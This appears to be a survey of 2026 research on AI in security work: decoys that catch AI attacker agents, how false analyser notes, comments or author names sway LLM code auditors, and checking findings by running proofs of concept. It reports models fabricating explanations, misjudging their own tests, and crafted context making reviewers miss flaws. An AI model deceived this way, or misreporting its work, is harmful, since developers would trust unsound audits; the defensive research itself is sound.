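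A model may recognise a decoy and still choose to attack it. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), by the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study in which 21 models examined 174 pieces of information about possible targets and marked what they would attack. The models chose decoys in 78.5% of cases, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers. Models that had described something as a trap still chose to attack a trap 73% of the time. The models also picked out real weaknesses more often than the humans did (77.6% to 44%), and the decoys did not distract them from these.

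Horizon3.ai sells security products. Marking a line in a questionnaire also has no consequences for a model, whereas an agent that made the same choice in a real network could set off an alarm. Still, the result suggests that decoys may be better at revealing AI intruders than at diverting them.

### Moving the intruder to a copy

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested two newer attackers in November 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-source attack framework ARTEX running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Criminals and spies were using ARTEX within weeks of its release in July, which makes this laboratory test unusually close to real attacks.

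Before each attack, a defending model read the application's source code and planned decoy pages and fake credentials. Once a client touched a decoy or attacked a page the model had marked as risky, a router sent all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

On 40 tasks with known critical flaws, Opus 4.8 compromised the real application in 26 without the defence and in 5 with it. ARTEX compromised it in 20 without the defence and in none with it, although only 31 of its 40 defended runs were valid. On 20 new tasks not used to design the defence, ARTEX went from 15 to none. With the defence, it broke into the copy instead in 14 of the original tasks and 12 of the new ones. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests.

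The decoys also misled ARTEX, which reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of its 110 valid runs against two versions of the defence. In 20 of those 30 runs, it had not broken into anything, so the finding came from the decoy alone. In one run, ARTEX tried a leaked administrator password and called it a decoy when the login failed, but then reported a secret key from the same file as real. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs. The two attackers had different instructions and recorded their results differently, so the contrast may not be entirely due to the models.

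The experimental setup favoured the defence because each client had its own connection, so the router could always tell which requests came from the attacker. A real intruder could change addresses and appear to be a new client. The researchers also made only one valid attempt per task and did not test simply blocking the same clients at the router.

### Detection or prevention

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) compared decoys with an ordinary repair. His test service had a debugging page that leaked a real access key, and a small open model used the key to export protected records in all 20 sessions. The model failed in all 20 sessions when he removed the page, and again in all 20 when he instead put a fake key on it, so the decoy protected the records no better than the repair did. But the model used the fake key in 19 of those sessions, which identified it as an intruder and led the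 system to block it.

A decoy's placement seems to matter. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the real key exposed and placed decoys elsewhere on the service. In both sessions, a somewhat larger model took the real key, exported the records and never touched a decoy. Two sessions with one small model are weak evidence, but defenders probably can't count on an agent to explore further once it has reached its goal.

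Decoy alarms are normally trustworthy because legitimate users have no reason to use a fake key. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, however, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the fake one from the debugging page, used it and lost its access. If an organisation runs many agents and intruders are rare, occasional mistakes by its own agents could cause most of its alarms. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence of an intrusion, and responding with a reversible measure such as the 15-minute block he used.

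## Auditing source code when the model is told something false

A penetration-testing agent depends on responses that someone else controls, whereas a model that audits source code can check many claims about the code by reading it. But the auditing model usually receives other material too, including a prompt that words the task in a particular way. Review tools such as PR-Agent and CodeRabbit add the title and description that the contributor wrote for a proposed change. The model may also see the author's name, the verdict of an earlier scan, code comments and notes from a static analyser. Any of these can be false or out of date, and an author's name is not evidence of whether a particular function is safe.

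### True and false notes about the same code

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) measured how a static analyser's notes affect a model's verdict. The study used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public collection that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version. A model that understands the flaw should flag the vulnerable version and clear the repaired one. The study comprised 16,572 audits with eleven configurations of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, where a configuration is a model with its reasoning mode switched on or off.

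Liu and Gao wrote an analyser that lists the sensitive operations in a function, such as memory copies and array accesses. For each operation it gives assurances, which are conditions that always hold when the program reaches that point, and concerns, which are things the function does not guarantee. Because the researchers could see each repair, they could also write notes they knew to be false. They audited functions under six experimental conditions.

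| Condition | Notes the model received |
|---|---|
| No notes | None |
| All true notes | Everything the analyser reported |
| Relevant true notes | Only notes about operations near the repair |
| Irrelevant true notes | Only notes about other operations that raised a concern |
| False assurance | On a vulnerable function, a claim that the missing check exists |
| False alarm | On a repaired function, a claim that a check is missing |

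The main comparison is between false notes and relevant true notes on the same function. Both kinds of note point the model to the same operations, so any difference in its verdicts comes from whether the notes are true.

True notes helped very little. Accuracy rose by 2 points when the models saw all of the notes and by 4 to 6 points when they saw only the relevant ones, and either gain could be chance. The models could probably work out most of the information without the notes. In a preliminary test, deepseek-chat made 337 claims about the structure of short Python programs, such as which lines would run, and none was wrong. When it audited C code, its mistakes were mostly omissions and poor judgements about what the structure meant.

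### A missing length check

This short C function, written as an illustration, copies a name out of a network packet:

```c
1  int read_name(struct packet *p) {
2      char name[64];
3      if (p == NULL)
4          return -1;
5      uint16_t len = p->name_len;
6      memcpy(name, p->data, len);
7      return store_name(name, len);
8  }
```

Whoever sends the packet chooses the length. If it is more than 64, line 6 writes past the end of the array. A check before the copy that rejects any length above 64 fixes this.

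A true note about line 6 would be that nothing limits the length before the copy, and a false assurance would be that line 4 checks the length against 64. All line 4 does is return an error when there is no packet, so the model can refute the assurance by reading that line. The false assurances in the study also cited specific lines. In one, the line that supposedly checked an array index contained only a return statement.

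To refute the note, the model has to follow the length from the packet to the copy and see that line 4 contains no comparison. Liu and Gao found that models more often restated such an assurance as a fact and moved on to other operations. A model that did this here would find little else wrong with the function and would probably call it safe.

Now suppose the model receives the repaired function with a note falsely warning that nothing limits the length. It looks at the copy operation, finds the new check just above it and reports that the note is wrong. A false alarm leads the model to the code that disproves it, whereas a false assurance gives the model a reason not to check.

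### Assurances and alarms

With true notes, deepseek-chat found 75% of 83 vulnerable functions. With false assurances, it found 64%, missing ten functions it had found with true notes and finding one it had missed. Detection rates also fell significantly for four of the seven models that Liu and Gao tested later, by 19 percentage points for both glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max.

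The drop in detection depended on the functions as well as the model. False assurances had almost no effect on qwen-plus with the original set of functions, but they cut its detection rate from 89% to 78% on a later set. A team that tested one model on a small sample could easily conclude that false assurances didn't affect it.

False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and in two they raised it. Deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of repaired functions when given true notes and 79% when given false alarms. For deepseek-flash with reasoning, the figures were 37% and 55%.

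This may be because the models generally disputed false alarms more often than false assurances in their written answers. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances, according to a rule that searched for phrases such as "false positive". The rule missed some disputes, so Liu and Gao also had two models label a sample of answers. From these labels, they estimated that the answers rejected 70–81% of false alarms and 43–50% of false assurances. Qwen-plus was an exception, disputing false assurances somewhat more often than false alarms.

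False assurances might be harder to refute than false alarms, since the model has to establish that a check is absent instead of finding one that is present. To test this, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the notes separately from the audit and asked it to check each claim. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could therefore recognise most false assurances, but during an audit it often didn't check them. Difficulty may still explain part of the gap. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim in 48 of the repaired functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

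In the same test, deepseek-chat wrongly refuted 45% of the true concerns but only 2% of the true assurances. A model with this bias could dismiss real flaws when sorting a static analyser's alarms. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) reports that agents reduced a false positive rate of over 92% to as low as 6.3% on the OWASP Benchmark, a standard set of test programs. A buyer should ask how many real flaws such a filter also removed.

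### Measuring the pull of a false note

Accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model defers to its notes. Kimi-k2.6 flagged 79% of functions even with true notes, so a false alarm could hardly make it flag more. Liu and Gao instead measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, using true notes about the same operations as the baseline:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on vulnerable functions

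alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), on repaired functions

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

For example, suppose a model calls 30 of 100 vulnerable functions safe when given true notes and 41 when given false assurances. Its assurance shift is +0.11. If it calls 50 of 100 repaired functions vulnerable when given true notes and 44 when given false alarms, its alarm shift is −0.06, meaning that the alarms backfired. The asymmetry is 0.17. If the notes only made a model more or less willing to flag code in general, the two shifts would be about equal and the asymmetry would be close to zero.

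The shifts in this example are the averages for the seven later models. Their mean asymmetry, before rounding, was +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of +0.10 to +0.24, and it was positive for all of them except kimi-k2.6. Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, so they wrote down their hypothesis and analysis before running the others. They made that record public only after collecting the data, which makes it weaker than an ordinary preregistration.

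Most of the functions had at most 150 lines, and the models saw each one in isolation. In a real project, an incorrect assurance may concern a check in another file, which makes it harder to refute, so the effect could be larger. However, most configurations ran with reasoning switched off, and none used a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The study is therefore good evidence that the asymmetry exists, but not of how large it is in those companies' current models.

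### Wording, earlier verdicts and authors

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested context that makes no checkable claim about any line of code. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five open models judge the same code with a reassuring and an alarming version of the context.

The reassuring prompt about authorship attributed the code to a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, and the alarming one attributed it to a newly hired junior developer. In the prompts that varied the wording, one stressed that clearing safe code keeps development moving, and the other warned that a missed flaw could lead to a breach. The prompts with an earlier verdict stated that an automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable. Each kind of context also had another variant, such as asking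 the model to verify that code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify violations of them.

Susceptibility is the gap in a model's recall between the reassuring and alarming versions of a prompt, divided by its recall with a neutral prompt. A model that finds 60% of flaws with a neutral prompt, 50% with the reassuring version and 70% with the alarming one has a susceptibility of 20/60, or 33%. On average, susceptibility was 33.2% for wording, 23.5% for earlier verdicts and 18.4% for authors. The calculation ignores the direction of the gap, which was not always the expected one. When the prompt stated that an earlier analysis had found the code vulnerable, GPT-5.2's recall on C and C++ was about 9 points lower than with a neutral prompt.

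Wording was the only type of context that shifted every model's results in the expected direction. On C and C++ code, the sentence about keeping development moving cut recall by an average of 25 points compared with neutral wording, while the warning about a breach made almost no difference. Asking for violations raised recall by 16 points. A team that tests prompts only on vulnerable code could mistake this increase for better auditing.

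The models had mostly become more likely to flag any code, vulnerable or not. On PrimeVul's pairs, the false positive rate rose almost exactly as much as recall, and precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55. Half of those functions were vulnerable, so a precision of 0.5 means the model flagged sound and vulnerable functions at the same rate. Models may do better on ordinary code, because each sound function in these pairs is a repaired version of a vulnerable one and closely resembles it.

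Some of the extra detections were also correct only by luck. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions when told that the principal engineer had written them, but not with the neutral prompt or the junior developer's name. It identified the actual flaw in only two of the nine, and in five its explanation was clearly wrong. In one of those five, it reported a dangling pointer that did not exist, but the real flaw was a missing check that let a malformed file crash the program.

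Contributors control some of this context. Shahriar and colleagues showed in a simulated review tool that deliberately crafted context can make a model miss real flaws.

### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies found that reassurance makes models miss more flaws. Labeling the code as safe lowered recall on C and C++ by about 12 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18 for Qwen3 Coder, similar to the effect of false assurances on the worst-affected models in Liu and Gao's tests.

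Two studies disagree about how a false alarm affects a model's judgment of sound code. Shahriar and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1's false positive rate was about 20 percentage points higher when code was labeled "vulnerable" than when it was labeled "safe". Liu and Gao found that deepseek-chat cleared more repaired functions when it received a false alarm. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that context changes a model's general willingness to flag code. Liu and Gao argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because it would produce an asymmetry of zero.

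A likely reason for the difference is that their alarms were specific. Given a note that nothing limits the length on line 6, the model can look for a length check and find it. The label "vulnerable" doesn't identify a line or type of flaw, so no single check can refute it, and the model can keep searching until it finds something plausible, as GPT-5.2 did with the dangling pointer.

Other design differences could also matter. Shahriar and colleagues limited each explanation to ten words, which they acknowledge may have constrained the models' reasoning, while Liu and Gao asked for step-by-step reasoning with line numbers. Their baselines differed too. Giving the same model both a bare label and a specific note would be the clearest way to settle the question, but neither study did this. For now, a bare verdict looks like the worst thing to pass to a code auditor, because the model can't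 check it and it can push the answer in either direction.

### False comments in the code

A code comment can make a specific but false claim, such as that a database query is safe because an earlier review approved it. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested the effect of such comments using 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability. He gave eight models the programs without comments and again with comments written to discourage them from reporting a vulnerability.

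The comments made no significant difference to any model. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws without comments and 94% with them. GPT-5.2 went from 93% to 92%, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 92%, and DeepSeek Chat rose from 89% to 93%. Three open models had much lower detection rates, between 53% and 72%, but the comments did not reliably lower those either. Thornton also tried more elaborate comments on 30 of the programs, and they worked no better.

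The test was large enough to detect a drop of 10 points but could easily have missed one of 5. Its flaws were also easier to find than PrimeVul's. Ordinary static analysers could detect all of them, and the best models found nearly all of them without help. Shahriar and colleagues found that author names and earlier verdicts influenced models much less on flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice, than on flaws that require the model to follow a program's state. Building a database query by joining strings looks dangerous whatever comment is beside it. Thornton's result therefore shows that strong models resist false comments about easily recognised flaws, but not whether they do so for subtle ones. In his tests, only one program had comments that caused more than one model to miss the flaw, and it involved a multi-step Java authorization check.

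Thornton's scoring may also have missed some failures. A program counted a flaw as found if the reply contained a keyword for that type of flaw. A reply that repeated a comment's claim that there was "no SQL injection" could therefore count as a detection. He checked 14 replies to the more elaborate comments and found one such case.

A model can also reach the right verdict by believing a false comment. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that removes an entry from a cache, frees the entry's memory and then writes the entry's name to a log. This is a real flaw because the function uses memory after freeing it. An outdated comment suggested that an earlier call had already freed the entry, when that call only removed the entry's key from an index. The model reported the right kind of flaw in the wrong place, and a second model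 asked to judge the explanation accepted it. A developer who followed the report might change the wrong line and leave the flaw in place.

Hu and colleagues measured how often models gave unsupported explanations. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol, Sonnet-5 and a small Gemma model 64 pairs of functions with this type of flaw, and two security experts read the answers. About 60% of the correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The models correctly judged whether a function was vulnerable in 46–60% of cases, but named the correct type of flaw in only 3–16% of vulnerable functions.

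Sonnet-5 cited outside knowledge, such as CVE records, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of the claims it cited were wrong. The other three models almost never cited outside knowledge. The study covers one type of flaw and shows functions without the surrounding code, so the percentages may not apply to an agent that can open the rest of the project. The results still show that a correct verdict is weak evidence that the model understood the code, even for models released in 2026.

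### Does telling the model to be sceptical help?

The simplest remedy is an instruction. Thornton added a warning to treat all comments as untrusted, and the number of flaws that models found without comments but missed with them fell from 14 to 4. However, these counts include ordinary variation between runs, and the comments had no significant overall effect even without the warning. Telling models to follow a fixed method, tracing data from its source to where the program uses it, left 10 such misses. Thornton thinks the method made models less likely to notice unexpected patterns such as race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of events.

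Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) had more encouraging results outside security in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*. They asked two small models to find "code smells", which are signs of poor design, after falsely telling them that a static analyser had found nothing and that they should answer accordingly. Recall was between 0% and 18%, and rose to between 35% and 63% with a prompt that labelled the claim as unverified and asked for evidence from the code before a verdict. However, they tested this prompt on the same samples they had used to measure the problem, and their false prompts openly asked for the wrong answer, which real analyser notes don't do.

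Liu and Gao found a similarly large improvement, but it shrank on new code. Their best instruction turned each assurance into a claim for the model to verify. On the original 83 vulnerable functions, deepseek-chat's detection rate with false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On 66 other functions, it rose from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. They had chosen the instruction because it scored best of four on the original functions, so its advantage there probably included some luck. Tuning any audit prompt on a small set of known vulnerabilities risks the same overestimate.

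Three other changes to the notes had little effect on false assurances:

- Asking the model to quote the code before relying on a note raised detection by 11 points, but this was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several strategies.
- Removing all assurances made no difference when the assurances would have been false, and it cost 10 points of recall when they would have been true.
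- Printing the source line next to each citation did not help either, even though the line contradicted the note. In the example above, the model would have seen "return -1" right beside the claim that line 4 checks the length.

Outside security, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) similarly found that labels giving a tool's source and reliability only modestly reduced how often agents copied its wrong output into their answers.

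### Checking each note separately

The most successful remedy checked the analyser's claims in a separate call before the audit. In that call, the model receives only the function and the claims. It must quote the line that decides each claim and mark the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The auditing model then receives the notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicts. For the packet function, the model should report in the separate call that line 4 does not check the length, and the audit would start with that fact.

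Liu and Gao chose this method on one set of functions, fixed their hypotheses, and then tested it once on 300 unseen pairs. With false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66%, a gain that is unlikely to be chance, and its accuracy with true notes did not change. For qwen-plus, the detection rate with false assurances rose from 78% to 84%, while its detection of vulnerable functions with true notes fell by 5 points. Both of qwen-plus's changes could be chance.

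In the earlier development tests, listing the refuted claims worked better than deleting them, with gains of 13 and 6 points. Part of the benefit may come from the list itself, because when a tool wrongly claims that a check exists and another call refutes it, the refutation points to the flaw. In the final test, deepseek-chat did better with refuted false assurances than it had with true notes presented in the ordinary way. Most real notes will not be false about the line that contains a flaw, so a team should not expect a gain of 12 points on its own code.

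A static analyser's warnings can also serve as a list of things to check. When Thornton gave models such warnings and asked them to verify each one, they found 96.9% of the flaws and recovered 27 of the 57 they had previously missed. But his programs all contained flaws that analysers could detect, and he did not measure false positives. A model could therefore score well by agreeing with the warnings, and agreeing with a wrong one would not lower its score.

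Another approach is to check the model's explanation instead of the notes. Hu and colleagues built a tool called VERA that makes the model fill in a structured record of where the program allocates, frees and uses each piece of memory. Ordinary software compares most of the record with the source code, and a model handles only the parts that need interpretation. An outdated comment can still mislead the model, and in the cache example the record wrongly lists the earlier call as the one that frees the entry. But because that assumption is explicit in the record, the audit can compare it with the code and reject it. VERA exposed 87% of the reasoning errors that a model judging free-form explanations had missed. It works best for flaws that its designers can describe as a sequence of states, such as using memory after freeing it, and is harder to apply to errors in business rules.

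Separate checking doubles the number of model calls, although the extra calls are short. A team can make fewer extra calls by checking only assurances, since models already examine alarms more closely. The result is still one model's reading of the code, which is weaker evidence than a proof of concept, a program or input that demonstrates the flaw when run.

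## Confirming a suspected vulnerability by running it

Running a program can show whether a copy operation writes past the end of an array, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. But a run tests only what its author set up, so preparing it is much of the work.

### Six steps

Suppose a model reports that the packet function `read_name` from the previous section lets a remote attacker overwrite memory. A developer can check the report in six steps.

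1. Restate the claim as conditions that could turn out to be false. Here, an outsider must be able to send the packet and choose its length, nothing may limit the length before the copy, and a length above 64 must write outside the array. The developer also decides in advance what would count as success, such as a memory error on line 6 with a 65-byte name and none with a 64-byte name. This step catches misjudged severity, because it makes clear who could carry out the attack. It also brings out premises that the model accepted without comment.
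2. Confirm that the named function, file and call path exist, using a text search or an ordinary code analysis tool. This cheaply catches the crudest invented findings.
3. Build the exact version named in the report, with realistic settings. This catches false premises about the software, such as a claim that it still contains a flaw that its developers have already fixed.
4. Run a proof of concept in a container or virtual machine that has no access to real systems, since a model may have written the attack code. This catches invented findings that cite real code but describe it incorrectly.
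5. Run the same proof on a repaired version as a control. This catches crashes that have nothing to do with the claimed fault. If no repaired version exists, the developer can add the missing check to a copy.
6. Keep the raw logs, recorded by a script and not summarised by the model. This catches misreported tool output.

The control can have four outcomes:

| Vulnerable version | Repaired version | Likely meaning |
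|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Runs normally | The claim is probably right |
| Crashes | Crashes | The repair is incomplete, the proof triggers a different flaw, or the proof itself is faulty |
| Runs normally | Runs normally | Nothing is settled |
| Runs normally | Crashes | The repair may have introduced a new fault |

The second outcome can reveal a flaw that nobody had reported. The agent in *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) sometimes produced proofs of concept that still crashed the repaired program. It tries to run as much code as possible on the way to its target, so it can trigger other flaws.

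### InfraScope

*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes InfraScope, a system that looks for known flaws that recur in other projects. The study covers software for training, serving and connecting AI models, where separate projects often solve the same problem in similar ways. LLaMA-Factory, a tool for adapting models, loaded files from a location chosen by the user, using a function that can run code hidden in the file. A similar tool, ms-swift, had the same flaw but passed the location through a shell command, so a scanner that follows only direct function calls could miss the connection.

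One agent in InfraScope describes the known flaw, another searches the target project for an equivalent, and a third tries to verify each candidate. The verifying agent first compares the claim with the code and reaches one of four verdicts:

- The flaw is exploitable.
- It is exploitable only under stated conditions.
- The project uses a risky library but exposes no way to attack it.
- The candidate is not exploitable.

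If the flaw looks exploitable and the agent can set up the project safely, the agent writes a proof of concept and runs it in an isolated container. If it can't run the proof of concept, it lists the unresolved conditions so a developer knows what is left to check.

Dong and colleagues tested InfraScope with eight known flaws and 20 target projects, using DeepSeek-V3.2. It reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real by the researchers' own labels, a precision of 77%. Claude Code, working from the same known flaws, reported 64 candidates, of which 25 were real, a precision of 39%. The two systems also search differently, so the proofs may not explain the whole gap in precision.

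InfraScope found only 24 (35%) of the 69 real flaws that at least one of the three tools in the comparison had reported, and its recall would be lower if all three had missed some. Most of its misses were in code that it never properly inspected, because the researchers limited it to three rounds per project. When they allowed eight rounds on the project with the most misses, it reported the missing candidates, at about three times the cost.

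### PoVSmith and its judge

Applications often depend on libraries with known flaws, and developers want to know whether an attacker can reach those flaws through the application. *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (Kanchi, Zang and colleagues, 2026) presents PoVSmith, a tool that checks this for Java applications. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, finds the application's public methods that lead to the vulnerable library function. It writes a test for each method, modelled on an example from the library, then runs and revises the test. A separate script builds and runs the final test, and another model, GPT-5.1, uses the test and the logs to judge whether the test triggered the flaw.

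The researchers started with 49 applications from an earlier study. Fifteen would not compile, and one used a repaired version of the library, which shows why the build step matters.

For the remaining 33 applications, PoVSmith wrote 152 tests. The researchers checked them all by hand and found that 84 (55%) demonstrated the flaw. In 37 of the others, the application did not behave as a vulnerable one would, because its developers had either added protection or used the library in a way that an attacker couldn't exploit. Codex did not detect this and wrote a test anyway. Another 11 tests stopped with an unrelated error before they reached the vulnerable function. Results were worst for flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, where only 3 of 30 tests worked.

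Codex judged correctly whether its own test had demonstrated the flaw in 62% of cases. It was also wrong about whether the test compiled in 18 cases, which is why a script should record the result. GPT-5.1, which read the script's logs, did slightly better:

| GPT-5.1's verdict | Test demonstrated the flaw | Test did not |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the flaw | 69 | 34 |
| Did not, or could not tell | 15 | 34 |

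The judge was right in 103 of 152 cases (68%), whereas accepting every test would have been right in 55%. It accepted half of the 68 failed tests, so a third of the tests it passed on to developers had failed. It rated its confidence as "high" every time, so the ratings could not help developers find the errors.

A model that judges a test can repeat its writer's mistake because the writer also produced much of what the judge reads. In one test for a flaw in fastjson, a Java library, Codex called the right method but never showed that an attacker could run code. The test only compared the library's version number with 1.2.83, the first fixed version, and raised an error stating that it had detected a vulnerable version, so the log contained a line that looked like confirmation. Dong and colleagues similarly warn that a candidate report can bias the model that judges it. Models from the same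 developer may also share blind spots. GPT-5.1 judged 26 of 33 tests correctly when a Gemini model had written them and 24 of 33 when Codex had, but a difference of two tests could easily be chance.

Kanchi and colleagues plan to add the missing control by running each test with both the vulnerable and the repaired library. This should expose tests that fail for unrelated reasons, since they would fail both times. It probably would not expose the fastjson test, whose result changes with the version number. A better control would apply only the repair to the vulnerable library, without changing its version number.

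### Letting scanners decide

Another design gives the language model no part in deciding what to report. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) describes Tantular Cyber, which checks code on a developer's own computer. Its findings come from two conventional scanners, and a small local model only explains each one in Indonesian. The software prevents the model's text from changing a finding. The tool never runs the code it scans, so it labels every finding as unverified.

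In tests on 33 synthetic cases in October 2026, the scanners found 43 of 47 faults and raised eight false alarms, for a precision of 84% and a recall of 91%. They found only three of seven faults in real projects, but that sample is too small to estimate a rate.

The explanations were much less reliable. In only 57% of them did every cited name and line number come from the evidence the model had received, compared with 95% for Qwen3 8B, another small model. Ghifiardi and Rachman could not later reproduce the 57% because they had not kept the outputs. In two other runs whose outputs they had kept, every failing explanation named something in the code that was absent from the evidence.

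With a shorter prompt, 65% of the model's 80 explanations were sound, counting as failures the 8 in which it cited nothing. The calculation that showed an apparent rise from 56% to 72% left those 8 out.

This design stops a model from inventing a finding, but the model can still invent a name that sends a developer to the wrong function. The software could catch that by searching the evidence for each name, as in step 2. The main drawback is that the scanners' rules cover only five types of flaw. The false alarms also remain, since nothing runs the code to rule them out.

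### What running the code cannot settle

In most of InfraScope's seven false positives, the suspicious code did run but gave an attacker no new capability. InfraScope flagged a notebook component of IsaacSim, a robot simulator, for executing user-supplied code, but a notebook is meant to run code for an authorised user. In Model-Optimizer, the operator chose the suspicious files, so an attacker had no obvious way to supply them.

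These cases cross no security boundary, meaning that nobody gains access or control they didn't already have. A crash can also be documented behaviour, or happen only with settings that no real user would choose. Maintainers of projects such as curl have to judge this even when a report includes a working reproducer. The conditions written down in step 1 help, but someone has to know how people use the software.

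A failed run doesn't prove that code is safe either. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which autonomous systems found and repaired flaws in real software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed its final, held in August 2025. One flaw crashed the program only on the second execution. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default, but some teams ran theirs only once and so discarded valid ones. Another flaw showed up only when a particular error detector was built into the program, and just one team handled it correctly.

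If a proof of concept triggers a flaw in 5% of independent runs, all ten of ten runs will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and all 100 of 100 runs about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). Repetition does not help if the build or the error detector is wrong.

The competition also asked teams to assess 13 static analyser warnings, five of them false. Three teams mainly confirmed warnings by matching them to crashes, so they could not reject false ones. Two of these teams confirmed only true warnings, but Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, matched crashes to two false ones. Two other teams relied on a model's judgement, which allowed them to reject warnings, and they assessed 10 and 9 of the 13 correctly.

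### Repeating the audit

A run can confirm only what an audit has already suggested, and a single audit may miss the flaw. Security researcher Sean Heelan measured this in May 2025 with o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, asked it 100 times to look for a memory flaw that he had already found in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. The model had no tools and saw about 3,300 lines. It found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66, and Heelan counted 28 false positives. (The figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.)

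At that rate, 28 runs would give about a 90% chance of finding the flaw at least once, along with roughly eight false reports. When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. But those runs also produced a report of a similar flaw he hadn't known about, which became CVE-2025-37899. He estimated the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50.

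Newer models also vary from run to run, so Neef and colleagues recommend repeating an audit several times. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from the security company Snyk, models scanned the same JavaScript code five times. Of 158 findings that matched ones from Snyk's own analyser, 134 (85%) appeared in all five scans. Of 161 other findings, 22 (14%) appeared in all five and 80 appeared once. Some of these other findings may be real flaws that Snyk's analyser missed, and Snyk has an interest in treating its product as the reference.

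Agreement within a single run also suggests which findings will recur. In the ten scans of the Pillow image library by Wu and colleagues, 73% of the findings that rested on several separate judgements appeared in every scan, compared with 16% of those that rested on one. A team that can't run a proof for every finding could start with those that recur. But a rare finding can still be real, as Heelan's was, and a model can misread the code the same way every time.

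### Patches that pass the tests

Heelan's repair for the flaw he had found by hand was inadequate. The kernel freed memory that other code might still use, and he proposed clearing the pointer to it immediately afterwards. When he read o3's report on the second flaw, he realised that another connection could use the pointer in the short gap between the two operations. Some of o3's reports on the first flaw contained the same mistake, while others explained why his repair would fail.

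A patch can also stop a crash but break a feature. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, whose `range()` function lists the values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP wrongly treated the inputs as text. The developers corrected the faulty type check, while a more defensive patch raises an error unless both inputs are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the defensive one also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. Only the test that the developers added with their fix reveals the difference.

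Le and colleagues therefore check a patch in four stages. They rebuild the program, run the proof of concept ten times, run the project's existing tests, and then run the tests the developers wrote for their own repair. Across 112 past bugs in 84 projects, models often stopped the crash, but their pass rates on the developers' tests were low, and newer models did only marginally better. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which is old by late 2026. The developers' tests can also reject a safe patch that handles an unusual input differently, and they don't exist for a new flaw.

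The experts who reviewed patches for Zhang and colleagues found the same problem. The researchers gave the proofs for the competition's 63 planted flaws to two coding agents, Claude Code and a simpler one, MultiRetrieval. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The experts rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check (38%) and 26 of the 57 MultiRetrieval patches that did (46%).

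For infinite loops, agents often capped the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges. Another patch removed a call that freed memory, which created a memory leak.

*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found that 24.8% of the model-written security patches it tested were fully correct, while 10.3% kept the program working but left it insecure. Developers are most likely to accept these insecure patches by mistake, because the program appears normal. Automatic checks can also miss differences in quality. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), experts preferred patches from the tool Kumushi to those from Codex by a margin of 20%, but the automatic checks did not show this gap.

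### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored mistakes

The competition gave up to two points for a proof that crashed the program, six for a patch and one for a correct verdict on a warning, with higher scores for faster work. The organisers' scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), then multiplied each team's total on a challenge by

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

where r is the share of the team's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. A team with 90% accuracy kept 99.99% of its points, one with 50% kept about 94%, and one with 20% kept about 59%.

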